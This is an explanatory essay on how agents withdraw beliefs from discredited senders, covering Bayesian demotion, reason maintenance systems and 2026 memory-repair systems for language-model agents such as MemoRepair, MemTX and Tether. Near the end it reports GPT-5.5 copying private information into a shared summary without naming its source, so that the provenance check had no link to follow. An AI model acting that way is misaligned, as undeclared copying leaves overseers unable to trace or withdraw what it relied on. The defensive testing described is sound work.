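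Deletion is simple and cautious, but it ignores the remaining chance that the scout did look. It is also hard to undo if the planner hasn't kept a copy. Demotion avoids both problems but requires an estimate of how often an unreliable scout is right.

That estimate determines whether the planner should go as far as believing the opposite. Suppose the unreliable kind of scout is right only 20% of the time, instead of half the time. From an even prior, the scout's report first takes the planner's belief in an open bridge to

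0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80.

The exposed error then lowers r, the chance that the scout is the reliable kind, from 0.8 to 0.2. The new belief is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.35

which is below the starting point of 0.5. The planner should now think that the bridge is probably closed, although nobody has said so. With the other figures unchanged, this happens only if the unreliable kind is right less than about 36% of the time. A merely careless scout is unlikely to do that badly on a yes-or-no question, so one dry depot doesn't justify believing the opposite.

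Whether to recheck depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose driving to a closed bridge and back wastes five hours, a southern route takes two hours longer than the bridge, and inspecting the bridge by drone delays the trip by half an hour. The table gives the expected delay in hours.

| Belief that the bridge is open | Go north unchecked | Go south | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86, before the depot | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.78 |
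| 0.63, report demoted | 1.85 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| 0.50, report deleted | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.35, opposite more likely | 3.25 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

Before the depot, the inspection isn't quite worth the delay. Afterwards it is the best choice in every row, so the planner can send the drone without first deciding exactly how bad the scout is. Without a drone, the choice of treatment would matter, because a planner that demotes the report still goes north and one that deletes it goes south. A recheck must also come from another source, since asking the scout whether it is sure adds little if it never left camp.

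### What a second sender saves

Suppose a truck driver who is right 90% of the time also reported the bridge open this morning. If the driver checked the bridge independently of the scout, its report multiplies the odds that the bridge is open by nine. The two reports together raised the planner's belief to 0.98. After the depot, the scout's contribution shrinks but the driver's doesn't, so the belief falls only to 0.94 and the planner can keep its route.

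If the driver only repeated what the scout told it, the driver's report adds no evidence. The belief should have been 0.86 from the start, and it should fall to 0.63 after the depot. A planner that had treated the reports as independent would have to lower its belief from 0.98 to 0.63.

Often the planner won't know whether the driver looked or copied the scout. If it starts out thinking there is an even chance that the driver copied, its belief after the depot is 0.75, lower than the midpoint between 0.94 and 0.63. A copier always agrees with the scout, whereas a driver who looked might not have, so their agreement raises the chance that the driver copied from 0.5 to 0.62.

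Whether independent support survives depends on how the agent stores it. In *An Comparative Analysis of Different Models of Belief Revision*, Tamargo, Falappa and García store a separate copy of a claim for each informant who made it, even though the copies look redundant. This lets the planner withdraw the scout's entry for "the bridge is open" and keep the driver's.

But an entry in the driver's name doesn't show where the driver got the claim. In Konieczny and colleagues' method, a sender's score depends only on its own messages and the oracle's. If the driver repeated the scout's report on the bridge but not the one on fuel, it keeps a perfect score after the depot. The scout's discredited bridge report is then replayed near the end, under the driver's name, and can override an honest sender who has made one mistake. Scoring senders separately is reasonable when they work separately,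 but agents that forward each other's messages need to record the original source as well as the latest sender.

### Limiting the change by subject and by date

A scout that was wrong about fuel may still be reliable about bridges, so the planner may want to re-evaluate only some of its reports. Perrussel and Thévenin note that an agent could divide its vocabulary into subjects and rank its informants separately on each. The replay can do this if the agent treats "the scout on roads" and "the scout on stores" as two senders with separate scores.

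The three-sender example turns out differently when messages are split into single claims and each sender has a separate score for each subject. Sender 2's errors about fuel no longer lower its score on ferries. No sender has a known error about the ferry, so the agent goes by the latest message and still believes that the ferry isn't running. Whether that belief should have changed depends on whether a sender that is wrong about fuel is also more likely to be wrong about ferries. Replaying the messages can't settle that, so whoever sets up the scores has to decide.

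A message's date matters most when someone has taken over the sender. In the scout example, 40 true reports are followed by four false ones from an impostor on the scout's radio. Under δ₄, the scout scores 40/44, or 0.91. Several of the other scoring functions give recent messages more weight, and if each message counts 10% less than the one after it, the score falls to 0.65. But this lower score applies to all the scout's reports, so the 40 honest ones lose rank too.

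A further problem is that Konieczny and colleagues let a sender's later messages override its earlier ones. They do this because the sender may have learned something or corrected a mistake, but after a takeover the earlier messages should take priority. If the real scout reported the bridge open and the impostor then reports it closed, the replay accepts the impostor's report. The planner can avoid this by splitting the sender at the date of the takeover, so that the scout keeps a perfect score for everything before it and the impostor gets zero.

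The planner may know that date only roughly. Suppose an impostor sent the false fuel report at noon, having taken over the radio at some point since eight o'clock, with every moment equally likely. A bridge report sent at nine has a one-in-four chance of coming from the impostor. If the impostor's reports carry no information, the planner's belief in an open bridge should be

0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.77.

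For a report sent at eleven, it should be 0.59. If the planner has reason to think the impostor always reports the opposite of the truth, the figures are 0.65 and 0.22, so it should treat the later report as a sign that the bridge is closed.

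## What must an agent record to be able to go back?

The repairs so far rely on stored messages, each with its sender and date. But by the time the convoy reaches the depot, the planner has also drawn conclusions that no message contains, such as that the northern route is usable and that the convoy will arrive by noon. It may also have told the town to expect the convoy. To withdraw these conclusions, the planner needs a record of what it derived each one from.

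Since the 1970s, computer scientists have built systems that keep such records, called *truth maintenance* or *reason maintenance* systems. The program that draws conclusions passes each inference to a separate component, which stores it and works out what the agent should still believe when something changes.

### Keeping the reasons for each belief

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes Doyle's 1979 system, which stores one or more *justifications* for each belief. A justification lists other beliefs that the agent must hold and, optionally, some that it must not hold. The agent keeps a belief as long as at least one of its justifications is valid, and drops it when none is.

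The optional list lets the agent make assumptions. The planner can believe "the scout is reliable" for as long as it doesn't believe "the scout has failed a check". Suppose the scout has also reported that the road beyond the bridge is clear, and that a truck driver who checked the bridge separately has reported it open. The planner then has these justifications:

| Belief | Justifications |
|---|---|
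| The bridge is open | The scout's report, and the scout is reliable; or the driver's report, and the driver is reliable |
| The road beyond is clear | The scout's report, and the scout is reliable |
| The northern route is usable | The bridge is open, and the road beyond is clear |
| The convoy will arrive by noon | The northern route is usable |

When the convoy finds the tanks dry, the planner marks this as contradicting its belief that the depot has fuel. The planner has to do this because the maintenance system can't interpret the beliefs. The system traces the fuel belief back to the assumption that the scout is reliable, then defeats that assumption by adding a justification for "the scout has failed a check". The belief that the road is clear loses its only justification, so the planner drops it, then the route, then the arrival time. It still believes that the bridge is open, because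 the driver's report supports that belief.

This works only if the planner has made the scout's reliability an explicit assumption. Doyle's system resolves contradictions by retracting assumptions, never premises. If the planner had entered "the depot has fuel" as a premise, the system would have left both the contradiction and the scout's other reports in place.

Justifications must also rest on something other than each other. Suppose the dispatcher makes a claim only because the driver made it, and the driver makes it only because the dispatcher did. If the planner records both links, each claim has a justification, but the system accepts neither because the argument is circular. Two agents therefore can't sustain a rumour by quoting each other once its original source is gone, provided the planner knows whom they are quoting.

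### Keeping the assumptions behind each belief

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. To find out what it would believe if the scout were reliable after all, the planner has to switch that assumption back on and let the system update everything. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) avoids this by also storing a *label* for each belief, which lists every minimal set of assumptions that is enough to derive it.

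Here {scout} stands for the assumption that the scout is reliable, and the other senders are written the same way. The label for the bridge contains two sets, {scout} and {driver}, because either sender is enough. The label for the road contains only {scout}. To find the label for the route, the system combines each set for the bridge with each set for the road, which gives {scout} and {scout, driver}. It discards the larger set because {scout} alone is sufficient.

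Now suppose a patrol independently reports that the road is clear. The road's label becomes {scout}, {patrol}, and the combinations for the route are {scout}, {scout, patrol}, {scout, driver} and {driver, patrol}. The system discards any set that contains a smaller sufficient set, which leaves {scout} and {driver, patrol}. The planner can now stop relying on the scout and keep the route, and it can see this from the label before deciding what to do about the scout.

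DeCoste (1991) lists four requirements for a correct label: no set in it may be contradictory, every set must be enough to derive the belief, no sufficient set may be missing, and no set may contain another. De Kleer notes that the label is the same whatever order the assumptions and justifications arrive in. The planner therefore can't end up preferring a bridge merely because it heard about that bridge first.

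If a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system records it as a *nogood* and removes it, and every set containing it, from all labels. This is useful when the planner doesn't know why the scout was wrong. Suppose it had assumed separately that the scout looked this morning and that the scout could see into the tanks. Since the depot is dry, these assumptions can't both be true, so {looked, saw tanks} becomes a nogood, but {looked} remains in the bridge's label. The planner can then compare two possibilities. If the scout never looked, the belief about the bridge depends on the driver alone. If the scout looked but couldn't see into the tanks, its bridge report still counts. Doyle's system would have to choose one assumption to defeat.

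Both systems can show that the planner's belief about the bridge depends on the scout, but neither represents degrees of belief, so neither can show that this belief should fall from 0.86 to 0.63. The planner can use them to identify which probabilities to recompute, but it needs a separate model to calculate the new values.

### What the records cost

Doyle's system can update in at worst cubic time in the number of beliefs involved if every justification requires only that certain beliefs be present. If some justifications also require that a belief be absent, as in the assumption about the scout, the worst-case time is exponential.

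With De Kleer's labels, the planner can answer later questions quickly, because it only has to check whether one set of assumptions contains another. Building the labels can take a lot of computation, since n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations. De Kleer considers the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it stores only minimal sets and a few small nogoods usually rule out most of the rest. But Provan (1988) shows that for almost all logical expressions, the computation needed to find the minimal sets grows exponentially with the number of assumptions.

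The size of a label depends heavily on how the planner chooses its assumptions. Suppose a route has ten legs, and the scout and the driver have each reported every leg clear. If the planner makes one assumption per sender, the route's label contains only {scout} and {driver}. If it makes one per report, it can rely on either sender for each leg, so the label contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. With twenty legs, the label contains more than a million sets, while the number of justifications grows only from 21 to 41. One assumption per sender keeps the label small, but the planner then can't distinguish reports from before and after a scout was replaced at noon. A separate assumption for each subject and period is a reasonable compromise.

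The planner can also avoid computing complete labels. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* describes an algorithm that uses a cost function to choose which sets to explore. The number of sets it explores grows only polynomially with the number of assumptions, even on problems whose full labels are exponentially large.

Reversing a withdrawal can also take a lot of computation. De Kleer recommends attaching an assumption to any justification that might have to be withdrawn, then declaring that assumption contradictory to withdraw the justification. This removes the justification's effects quickly, but restoring them means deleting a nogood, which may affect every label. If the scout might later be cleared, the planner should instead leave {scout} in the labels and check what holds without it.

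### Attaching the sender's name

Many agent systems keep a simpler record. Jason, a programming language for agents, stores the scout's message as `open(north_bridge)[source(scout)]`. If the driver sends the same message, Jason adds the driver to the list of sources. The planner can then remove the scout and keep the belief, because the driver is still listed as a source. Beliefs from the agent's own observations have the source `percept`, and beliefs added by its own plans have the source `self` by default.

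With that default, the record doesn't show which senders a conclusion came from. If the planner stores "the northern route is usable" as a new belief, its recorded source is the planner, so removing the scout's name elsewhere has no effect on it. A programmer can add the original senders to the annotation, or have the planner derive the conclusion from a rule each time it needs it, so that the conclusion disappears when the reports are removed.

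In *From Signed Information to Belief in Multi-Agent Systems*, Perrussel, Lorini and Thévenin separate what a sender has said from what the receiver believes. The receiver records each statement as signed by its sender. It then forms its beliefs by accepting statements from the most reliable senders first, and adding those from less reliable senders where they are consistent with what it has already accepted. In their example, a detective questions two witnesses about a collision between three cars. One blames only the blue car and the other blames only the red car, so the detective can at first conclude only that the yellow car wasn't responsible. If he considers the first witness more reliable, he also concludes that the blue car was responsible.

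If he later comes to trust the second witness more, he can rebuild his beliefs from the same statements and blame the red car. The logic doesn't specify when he should do this, because receiving a statement leaves the reliability order unchanged. It also assumes that each sender's signed statements are consistent. If the scout corrects itself, the planner may have no possible state of the world that fits both messages. Perrussel and colleagues acknowledge that updates can make an agent's beliefs inconsistent.

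| What the planner stores | What it can undo | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Source annotations | A sender's reports, while keeping those that others also made | Conclusions stored under the planner's own name |
| Signed statements and a reliability order | Beliefs that follow from statements which lose to a more reliable sender | Claims that no other sender contradicts, if the order is all that changes |
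| Justifications | A belief and everything that rests on it | Conclusions whose derivation it didn't record |
| Labels | The same, under any combination of assumptions | The same; contradicted assumptions are also costly to restore |

An agent also needs to list who received its conclusions, because it can't take back a message it has sent. If the planner has told the town to expect the convoy by noon and later withdraws that conclusion, it needs this list to send a correction.

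### Do people keep track of their reasons?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people don't keep such records and don't need to. According to Doyle, Harman relied on experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs and often kept a belief after its original evidence had gone.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two such experiments, with a total of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them they had succeeded or failed. The experimenters then explained that they had assigned this result at random. Participants understood the explanation, but their ratings of their own ability still reflected the false result. In the second experiment, observers watched both the feedback and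 the debriefing, and their impressions of the participants persisted too. A debriefing that also discussed how such impressions can outlast their evidence was generally enough to correct participants' views of themselves.

This is weaker support for Harman than it looks. The participants could hardly have forgotten where their impression came from, because the experimenters had just reminded them. A participant who heard that she had done well may have thought of other occasions when she judged people correctly, and those memories would still count in her favour after the debriefing. (Psychologists have found a similar effect, the continued influence effect, when people read corrections to news reports.)

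An agent that perfectly records its justifications could make the same mistake. Suppose the scout tells the planner that the bridge is open, and the planner searches its files for confirmation and finds last week's photograph of trucks crossing. It stores the photograph as a separate justification, which remains after it stops trusting the scout. But the planner looked only for evidence that the bridge was open, and it did so because of the scout's report. To notice this bias, it would have to record why it searched and what else it found.

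### The case against keeping reasons

Harman's argument is part of a dispute between two views of rational belief. On the *foundations* view, an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, and should drop the belief when it no longer has one. On the *coherence* view, the origin of a belief doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with the agent's other beliefs. Doyle's 1979 system is an example of the first view, and many people read AGM as an example of the second.

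Harman favours coherence because of a principle he calls conservatism, that an agent may keep accepting something unless it has a special reason not to. Philosophers call this kind of view *epistemic conservatism*. The principle doesn't obviously protect the planner's belief about the bridge, because evidence that the scout was guessing looks like a special reason to reconsider whatever the scout said. But a planner without records can't tell which of its beliefs this reason applies to.

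Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of AGM, objects mainly to the effort involved. Doyle quotes him as writing, in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990), that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". Gärdenfors thinks the benefit is small, because agents rarely have to withdraw a justification and most of their beliefs would remain justified anyway.

He also argues that a coherence theory can recover many of the reasons without storing them, using an *entrenchment* ordering, which ranks statements by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Suppose you believe that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and you then give up the belief about rain. Whether you should keep the belief about the hat depends on how you rank "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" against "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat". You keep it if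 the first ranks higher and drop it if the second does, which is what you should do if Oscar wears a hat only because of the rain. The ordering therefore contains the information that the rain was his reason. Gärdenfors acknowledges, though, that one proposed way of reading reasons off an ordering can produce circles, in which three beliefs each count as a reason for the next.

Doyle replies that somebody has to put that information into the ordering and change it with every new inference. If the ordering captures everything in the reasons, updating it should take roughly as much work as updating the reasons. When a planner has just derived a route from two reports, storing the reports is simpler than re-ranking its beliefs.

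On psychology, Doyle answers that a useful computer system doesn't have to reason as people do. He also shows how to build Harman's conservatism into a reason maintenance system. Each time the agent adopts a belief, it adds a justification that is valid unless something has directly challenged the belief. The planner would then keep believing that the road is clear after losing the scout as a source. Deciding whether it should keep that belief is separate from deciding whether to store the reasons.

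*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* claims to prove the two theories mathematically equivalent, but equivalent theories can differ in how easy they are to use. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that the usual coherence reading of AGM is wrong because it ignores the distinction between derived and non-derived beliefs. The planner depends on that distinction when it withdraws a route because of a report.

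Gärdenfors's argument that keeping such records takes too much effort is most plausible for a person with a lifetime of beliefs from mostly sound sources. In a group of agents, one bad sender can affect many beliefs at once. If the planner holds 500 beliefs and 40 of them rest on the scout, a record lets it recheck only those 40 instead of rechecking all 500 or ignoring the problem. The planner also doesn't have to use the record every time. Doyle and Wellman propose revising part of a plan only when the expected benefit of finding and changing it outweighs the benefit of carrying on with the original.

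### When the source is already lost

An agent will still end up with beliefs it can't trace, for instance because it summarised old messages and deleted them. Philosophers discuss the human version as the *problem of forgotten evidence*. Most people who believe that E = mc² couldn't say where they learned it or what supports it, yet it seems reasonable for them to keep believing it. This is hard to explain under a strict foundations theory but easy under conservatism, since nothing has challenged the belief.

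But conservatism can protect a belief that is no better supported than its rival. In an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, a detective has equally good evidence against two suspects, Lefty and Righty, and knows that one of them is guilty. If he heard the evidence against Lefty first, simple conservatism seems to let him go on believing that Lefty did it. Kevin McCain's version avoids this by no longer protecting a belief when the reasons for its opposite are equally good. The detective can't apply that rule if he has forgotten his reasons for suspecting Lefty, because he no longer knows how good they are.

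An alternative is to treat an untraceable belief as a report from the agent's own past, and ask how often such reports are right. Suppose the planner finds only "north bridge: open" in its memory, stored this morning with no sender. It knows that 40% of this morning's reports on bridges came from the scout and the rest from senders that are right 90% of the time. Before the depot, with an even prior, its belief that the bridge is open should be

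0.4 × 0.86 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.88.

After the depot, the scout's 0.86 becomes 0.63 and the result falls to 0.79. The planner doesn't know whether the scout sent the report, so the scout's error still counts a little against the belief. With the delays used earlier for the drone inspection, this changes the decision. The expected delay from going north unchecked was 0.6 hours, against 0.7 with an inspection. It is now 1.0 hours, against 0.9, so the planner should send the drone.

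Until the drone reports back, the planner should mark the belief as having an unknown source and not use it to support anything the scout says. The belief may have come from the scout in the first place, so if the scout repeats that the bridge is open, the planner could mistake two messages from the same source for independent reports. The planner should also record an explicit assumption that its untraced beliefs are sound, so that it can withdraw them together if several turn out to be false. Once the drone has inspected the bridge, the planner can replace the old entry with one that names the drone and the time.

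## How do language-model agents withdraw stored information?

An agent built on a language model usually has a messier memory than the planner's, which has so far consisted of short, separate entries. Only the model's weights persist between sessions, so the software around it saves text from each session and puts some of it into later prompts. Much of the saved text is the model's rewriting of earlier text, which makes it hard to tell what a withdrawn message has affected.

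### What remains after a deletion

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, sort an agent's stored items into four kinds. In the planner's case they might be:

- *records*, such as the scout's original message about the bridge;
- *cached results*, such as a travel time that a routing program returned;
- *summaries*, such as a paragraph on the state of the roads this morning;
- *skills*, such as a saved procedure for supply runs that goes over the north bridge.

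A skill can be written instructions, a fixed chain of tool calls, or a small set of extra model weights trained on past tasks.

Suppose the planner deletes the scout's message. The summary still describes the bridge as open, and the saved procedure still includes crossing it. The next time someone asks for a route, the software retrieves the summary because it mentions the bridge, and the model treats its claim about the bridge as fact. Searching for the scout's name may not find the summary, which need not name the source of each claim. Classical reason maintenance avoids this problem by storing the justification for every conclusion, but most memory software for language models doesn't store these.

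*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, classified 435 works by what they do with stored information. Retrieval featured in 269 of them. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that stored information had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call these counts scoping estimates, not a census. They deliberately searched for work on rollback and related topics, so a poor search probably doesn't explain the shortage. The survey dates from June 2026, and several of the systems below are newer.

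### Withdrawing before repairing

MemoRepair, a system that Zhao and colleagues proposed in May 2026, keeps an *influence graph*, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the agent used the first to produce the second. A separate set of links connects items on similar topics and is used only for searching. A photograph and the scout's message may both concern the bridge, but that alone doesn't mean that withdrawing the message affects the photograph.

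A repair begins when someone deletes an item, corrects it, or changes a tool so that stored procedures no longer work with it. The system then does the following:

1. It follows the influence arrows from the invalid items to find everything derived from them, directly or indirectly.
2. It takes all of these items out of service.
3. For each derived item, it decides whether to recompute it, have a model rewrite it from the remaining evidence, adjust the trained weights, or remove it for good.
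4. It chooses which of the possible repairs are worth their cost.
5. It carries them out in order of dependence, tests each result, and returns only those that pass. If a repair fails, the item stays out of service, along with anything that needs it.

Withdrawal in MemoRepair is stricter than in Doyle's reason maintenance system, which keeps a belief if it has a second valid justification. If the road summary used reports from both the scout and the driver, MemoRepair withdraws it and then has a model rewrite it from the driver's report. Until the rewrite is finished, the planner has no road summary, so it can't act on the old one. Repair took about half as long without the initial withdrawal, but every affected item remained available until the repair was finished.

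### Choosing repairs with a minimum cut

Each repair i has a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ, and λ sets how much a unit of cost counts against a unit of value. The system chooses the set of repairs with the largest total of wᵢ − λcᵢ. If a repair uses other withdrawn items, the set must also include the repairs of those items.

Suppose the planner has deleted the scout's bridge report but still has the driver's. Four derived items are unavailable, and λ is 0.5. The values and costs below are invented for illustration.

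| Withdrawn item | Repair needs | Value | Cost | Value − 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road summary | The driver's report | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Northern route | Road summary | 5 | 4 | +3 |
| Arrival time | Northern route | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Supply-run procedure | Road summary | 2 | 8 | −2 |

Repairing the summary alone would give −2, but the route depends on the summary, and the arrival time depends on the route. Repairing all three gives −2 + 3 + 1 = 2, the highest possible total. Adding the procedure would lower the total to 0, so the procedure stays out of service.

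With four items one can check every combination, but with forty there are about a trillion. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by turning the choice into a standard problem about networks. They add two extra nodes, a source and a sink, and connect the items as follows:

- An arrow runs from the source to each item with a positive figure, with that figure as its capacity. Here the route gets 3 and the arrival time gets 1.
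- An arrow runs from each item with a negative figure to the sink, with capacity equal to the size of the figure. The summary and the procedure each get 2.
- An arrow with a capacity too large to be worth cutting runs from each item to whatever its repair needs.

A *cut* divides the network into a part containing the source and a part containing the sink. Its size is the total capacity of the arrows that cross from the source's part to the sink's. The system repairs the items on the source's side. Not repairing the route or the arrival time cuts the arrow to that item from the source, and repairing the summary or the procedure cuts the arrow from that item to the sink. Repairing the summary, the route and the arrival time cuts only the summary's arrow, so the cut has size 2. Repairing nothing cuts both arrows from the source, so the cut has size 3 + 1 = 4. The smallest cut always gives the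 best set of repairs, because its size is the sum of the positive figures (here 4) minus the total gain (here 2).

This gives an exact answer for a fixed λ. If the planner instead has a hard limit on total cost, the problem becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is much harder in general.

### What MemoRepair's zero means

Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems: Mem0, Zep/Graphiti, MemR³, A-Mem, O-Mem and TierMem. They used ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, and MemoryArena, which has tasks that extend over several sessions. After a deletion, correction or tool change, the six existing systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use, while MemoRepair left none.

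That zero follows from the design. If the graph contains every influence, the withdrawal step reaches every affected item, and a system that deleted them all would also score zero. The experiment is more informative about how much useful memory comes back. After deletions on ToolBench, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the items it hadn't marked for removal. Attempting every repair restored 24.6%, but MemoRepair incurred only 61% of that cost. A simpler rule based on the ratio of value to cost restored 20.3% and cost more than MemoRepair. On MemoryArena, only 5.1% came back after deletions, because most derived items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted one.

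Restoring memory also raised a task score, but Zhao and colleagues calculate that score based on which items are missing or out of date. It doesn't measure whether an agent finished its tasks.

The guarantee also depends heavily on complete records. Randomly removing 1% of the influence arrows left 17.7% of affected items in service, and removing 5% left 61.8%. One missing arrow can hide a whole branch of the graph. The measured rates are close to those expected if each item depended on a single chain of about 19 arrows.

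Withdrawing stored text doesn't change what a model has learned in training. For a skill stored as extra weights, MemoRepair without retraining withdrew all the outdated text but barely reduced what the weights retained. Retraining alone reduced what the weights retained but left outdated information in use in 83% of cases. If someone had trained a routing model on the scout's old reports, the planner would need to both withdraw the reports and retrain the model.

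### Holding a belief back until it has passed checks

An agent can also limit the damage by delaying when it can act on a stored claim. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the database transaction for this purpose, which groups several changes so that they take effect only if they pass a set of checks.

When the planner saves "the north bridge is open", MemTX first stores it as tentative, and other agents don't normally see it. The record includes its source, the planner's confidence in the claim, the records it came from, the period for which it is valid, and who may read it. To commit the claim, Li and colleagues apply four checks:

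1. **Evidence.** The planner's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority weight of at least 0.9.
2. **Validity.** The claim must apply at the current time.
3. **Conflict.** If another agent committed a different answer after this transaction began, MemTX rejects the claim as late. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
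4. **Dependencies.** None of the records behind the claim may be awaiting withdrawal.

The authority weight is a fixed measure of trust in the source, not a right to give orders. User input and highly trusted tools are in the top band.

MemTX also blocks actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, while tentative records of a relevant class, including the agent's own, are pending. The agent must commit or abandon its plan before taking such an action.

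If someone later revokes the scout's report, MemTX follows the derivation links and treats each item according to its type. It revokes beliefs such as "the northern route is usable" and quarantines summaries so that the agent can rebuild them. If the planner has taken a reversible action, such as booking fuel, MemTX logs that someone should reverse it. If the convoy has already left and can't be recalled, MemTX logs this as a leaked effect.

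### How well the staged memory works

Li and colleagues built 90 test cases in which bad or outdated information enters a shared memory. Sixty are traps and thirty are ordinary tasks, on which a system that blocks everything loses points. They ran MemTX and eight alternatives with five language models. They also had agents act on each system's stored beliefs in 24 refund episodes and counted how often an agent took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. The strongest alternative on the 90 cases was Cordon, an existing transaction system to which they had added cascading withdrawal.

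| Language model | Task success, MemTX | Task success, Cordon with withdrawal | Harm rate, MemTX | Harm rate, Cordon with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.956 | 0.822 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.811 | 0.678 | 0 | 0.167 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.922 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.250 |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, the difference in task success is not significant, but the difference in harm remains. No other system reached zero harm with any of the models.

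The researchers built this suite around the same six kinds of failure that MemTX is designed to prevent, and they reimplemented most of the competing systems themselves. The grading used fixed rules, so the scores don't reflect a lenient judge. Even so, the results show that the method works on the problems it was designed for, and are weaker evidence of how often those problems arise in practice.

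In the component tests, removing cascading withdrawal lowered task success by about eleven percentage points. Removing type-specific repair changed no scores, because revoking every derived item in the same way worked just as well on these cases. The benefit of type-specific repair is that it gives the planner a log of what it still has to undo.

### Copying without naming the source

In a harder suite of 56 cases tested by Li and colleagues, every method failed one group of cases with every model. In these cases, an agent reads private information, writes it into a shared summary, and then acts on the summary. MemTX can block the summary if the agent lists the private record as its source, but GPT-5.5 copied the content without listing the record, so MemTX had no link to check.

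The test is about privacy, but the gap affects withdrawal too. Suppose the planner reads the scout's message and writes "use the northern route" in its plan, without recording why. Revoking the message leaves the plan unchanged. Li and colleagues checked more than five million possible states of the protocol and verified that the repair is complete for every link in the store, but it can still miss a plan that has no recorded link to the message.

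The software could record the links instead of relying on the agent to declare them. For example, it could treat everything in the prompt as a source of whatever the model writes next. That would catch undeclared copying within the session. But it would also link the plan to every weather report and fuel estimate in the prompt, whether or not the plan used them, so withdrawing any one of them would withdraw the plan. Whether to use this method depends on how much harm a false link does compared with a missing one.

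### Extracting the links from a conversation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, provide some evidence on that. Their system, Tether, doesn't ask the agent to declare sources through a special interface. After each session, a language model reads the conversation and writes the memory. When it records that something passed a check, it also records what that result depended on. (The project shares three authors with MemTX.)

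In one example, a software library passes its security check. The library uses a component that relies on a signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, a user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that, someone asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory contains a true record that the library passed, but the key appears in neither that record nor the request. An agent with an ordinary memory published the library without checking it again.

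Tether withdraws stored results when the agent reads its memory. It follows the stored dependencies to find every passing result that depends on something recorded as having failed. It shows the agent these results as unsettled rather than failed, which is also the right status for an undercut report, and the agent can then rerun the check. Tether recalculates which results are unsettled at every reading and never writes this into memory. When Wang and colleagues stored the withdrawn results instead, the model that wrote later memories made more mistakes.

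The tests used simulated histories in which the agent could call a tool to check any item. The table gives results for items that had failed because of something they depended on.

| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item, across all items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Withdrawing every earlier result after any failure was as safe as Tether, but it needed about a third more checks. The planner could similarly recheck everything it has stored each time a sender makes a mistake. This is simple and requires no record of sources, but in a large group of agents some sender will nearly always have just made a mistake, so the planner would be rechecking almost constantly.

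In the MemoRepair tests, A-Mem and Graphiti left most affected items in use. They did far better here because the agent rechecked nearly everything. When Wang and colleagues told the agent to rely on its memory in another version of the test, it published 37% of the failing items with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti. An outdated item in memory does little harm if the agent rechecks it before acting, but with so much rechecking the memory saves little work.

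Tether does best when a single message contains both a result and what it depends on. The share of failing items that the agent published rose to 9.4% when the dependencies arrived in an earlier session than the result. It rose to 22.1% when they arrived after the result, because the model had to attach them to a result it had already stored and often didn't. The agent published one of 370 failing items when the recorded chain was complete, compared with 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Weaker models also recorded less, and with one of them the overall rate was 30%.

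In another test, removing 10% of the links raised the share of failing items published from 0.3% to 10.5%. Adding false links, up to a fifth of the number recorded, left that share unchanged and only caused extra checks. So when the software is unsure which sources to record, it should probably record too many rather than too few, at least where checking again takes little work.

### Repairing memory or reading the originals again

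All these systems maintain derived text and try to keep it correct. An agent can instead keep the original messages and reread them for each answer. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compares the two approaches on intensive-care records. The agent must list a patient's medications using only pharmacy documents, after someone has revoked or replaced one of them. Chu counts all the tokens, the units of text a model processes, that go into building, repairing and using the memory.

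Repairing only the affected items took five to ten times fewer tokens than rebuilding the whole memory. But on short records, the whole process still took more tokens than re-reading the documents. In one test with 20 patients, the Qwen model used on average 1,827 tokens to re-read the documents, 7,375 with targeted repair and 9,717 with a full rebuild. The extracted facts and summaries were longer than the original documents, so each later use took more tokens too.

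Chu expresses the extra tokens that memory takes over k later uses as a fixed amount plus k times the difference per use, which is nearly constant when the agent repeats the same task. If memory takes more tokens per use, no number of uses will offset the fixed amount. In the one short-record case where memory took fewer tokens per use, it saved 12.6 each time against a fixed amount of 8,213, so it would have needed about 652 uses to offset that amount.

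The result changed when Chu added laboratory results and nursing charts from the same patients, which brought the documents to about 10,000 tokens. Memory then became cheaper than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of this saving came from lost information, because 225 of the 520 attempts to extract facts from the added documents hit a length limit and stopped early.

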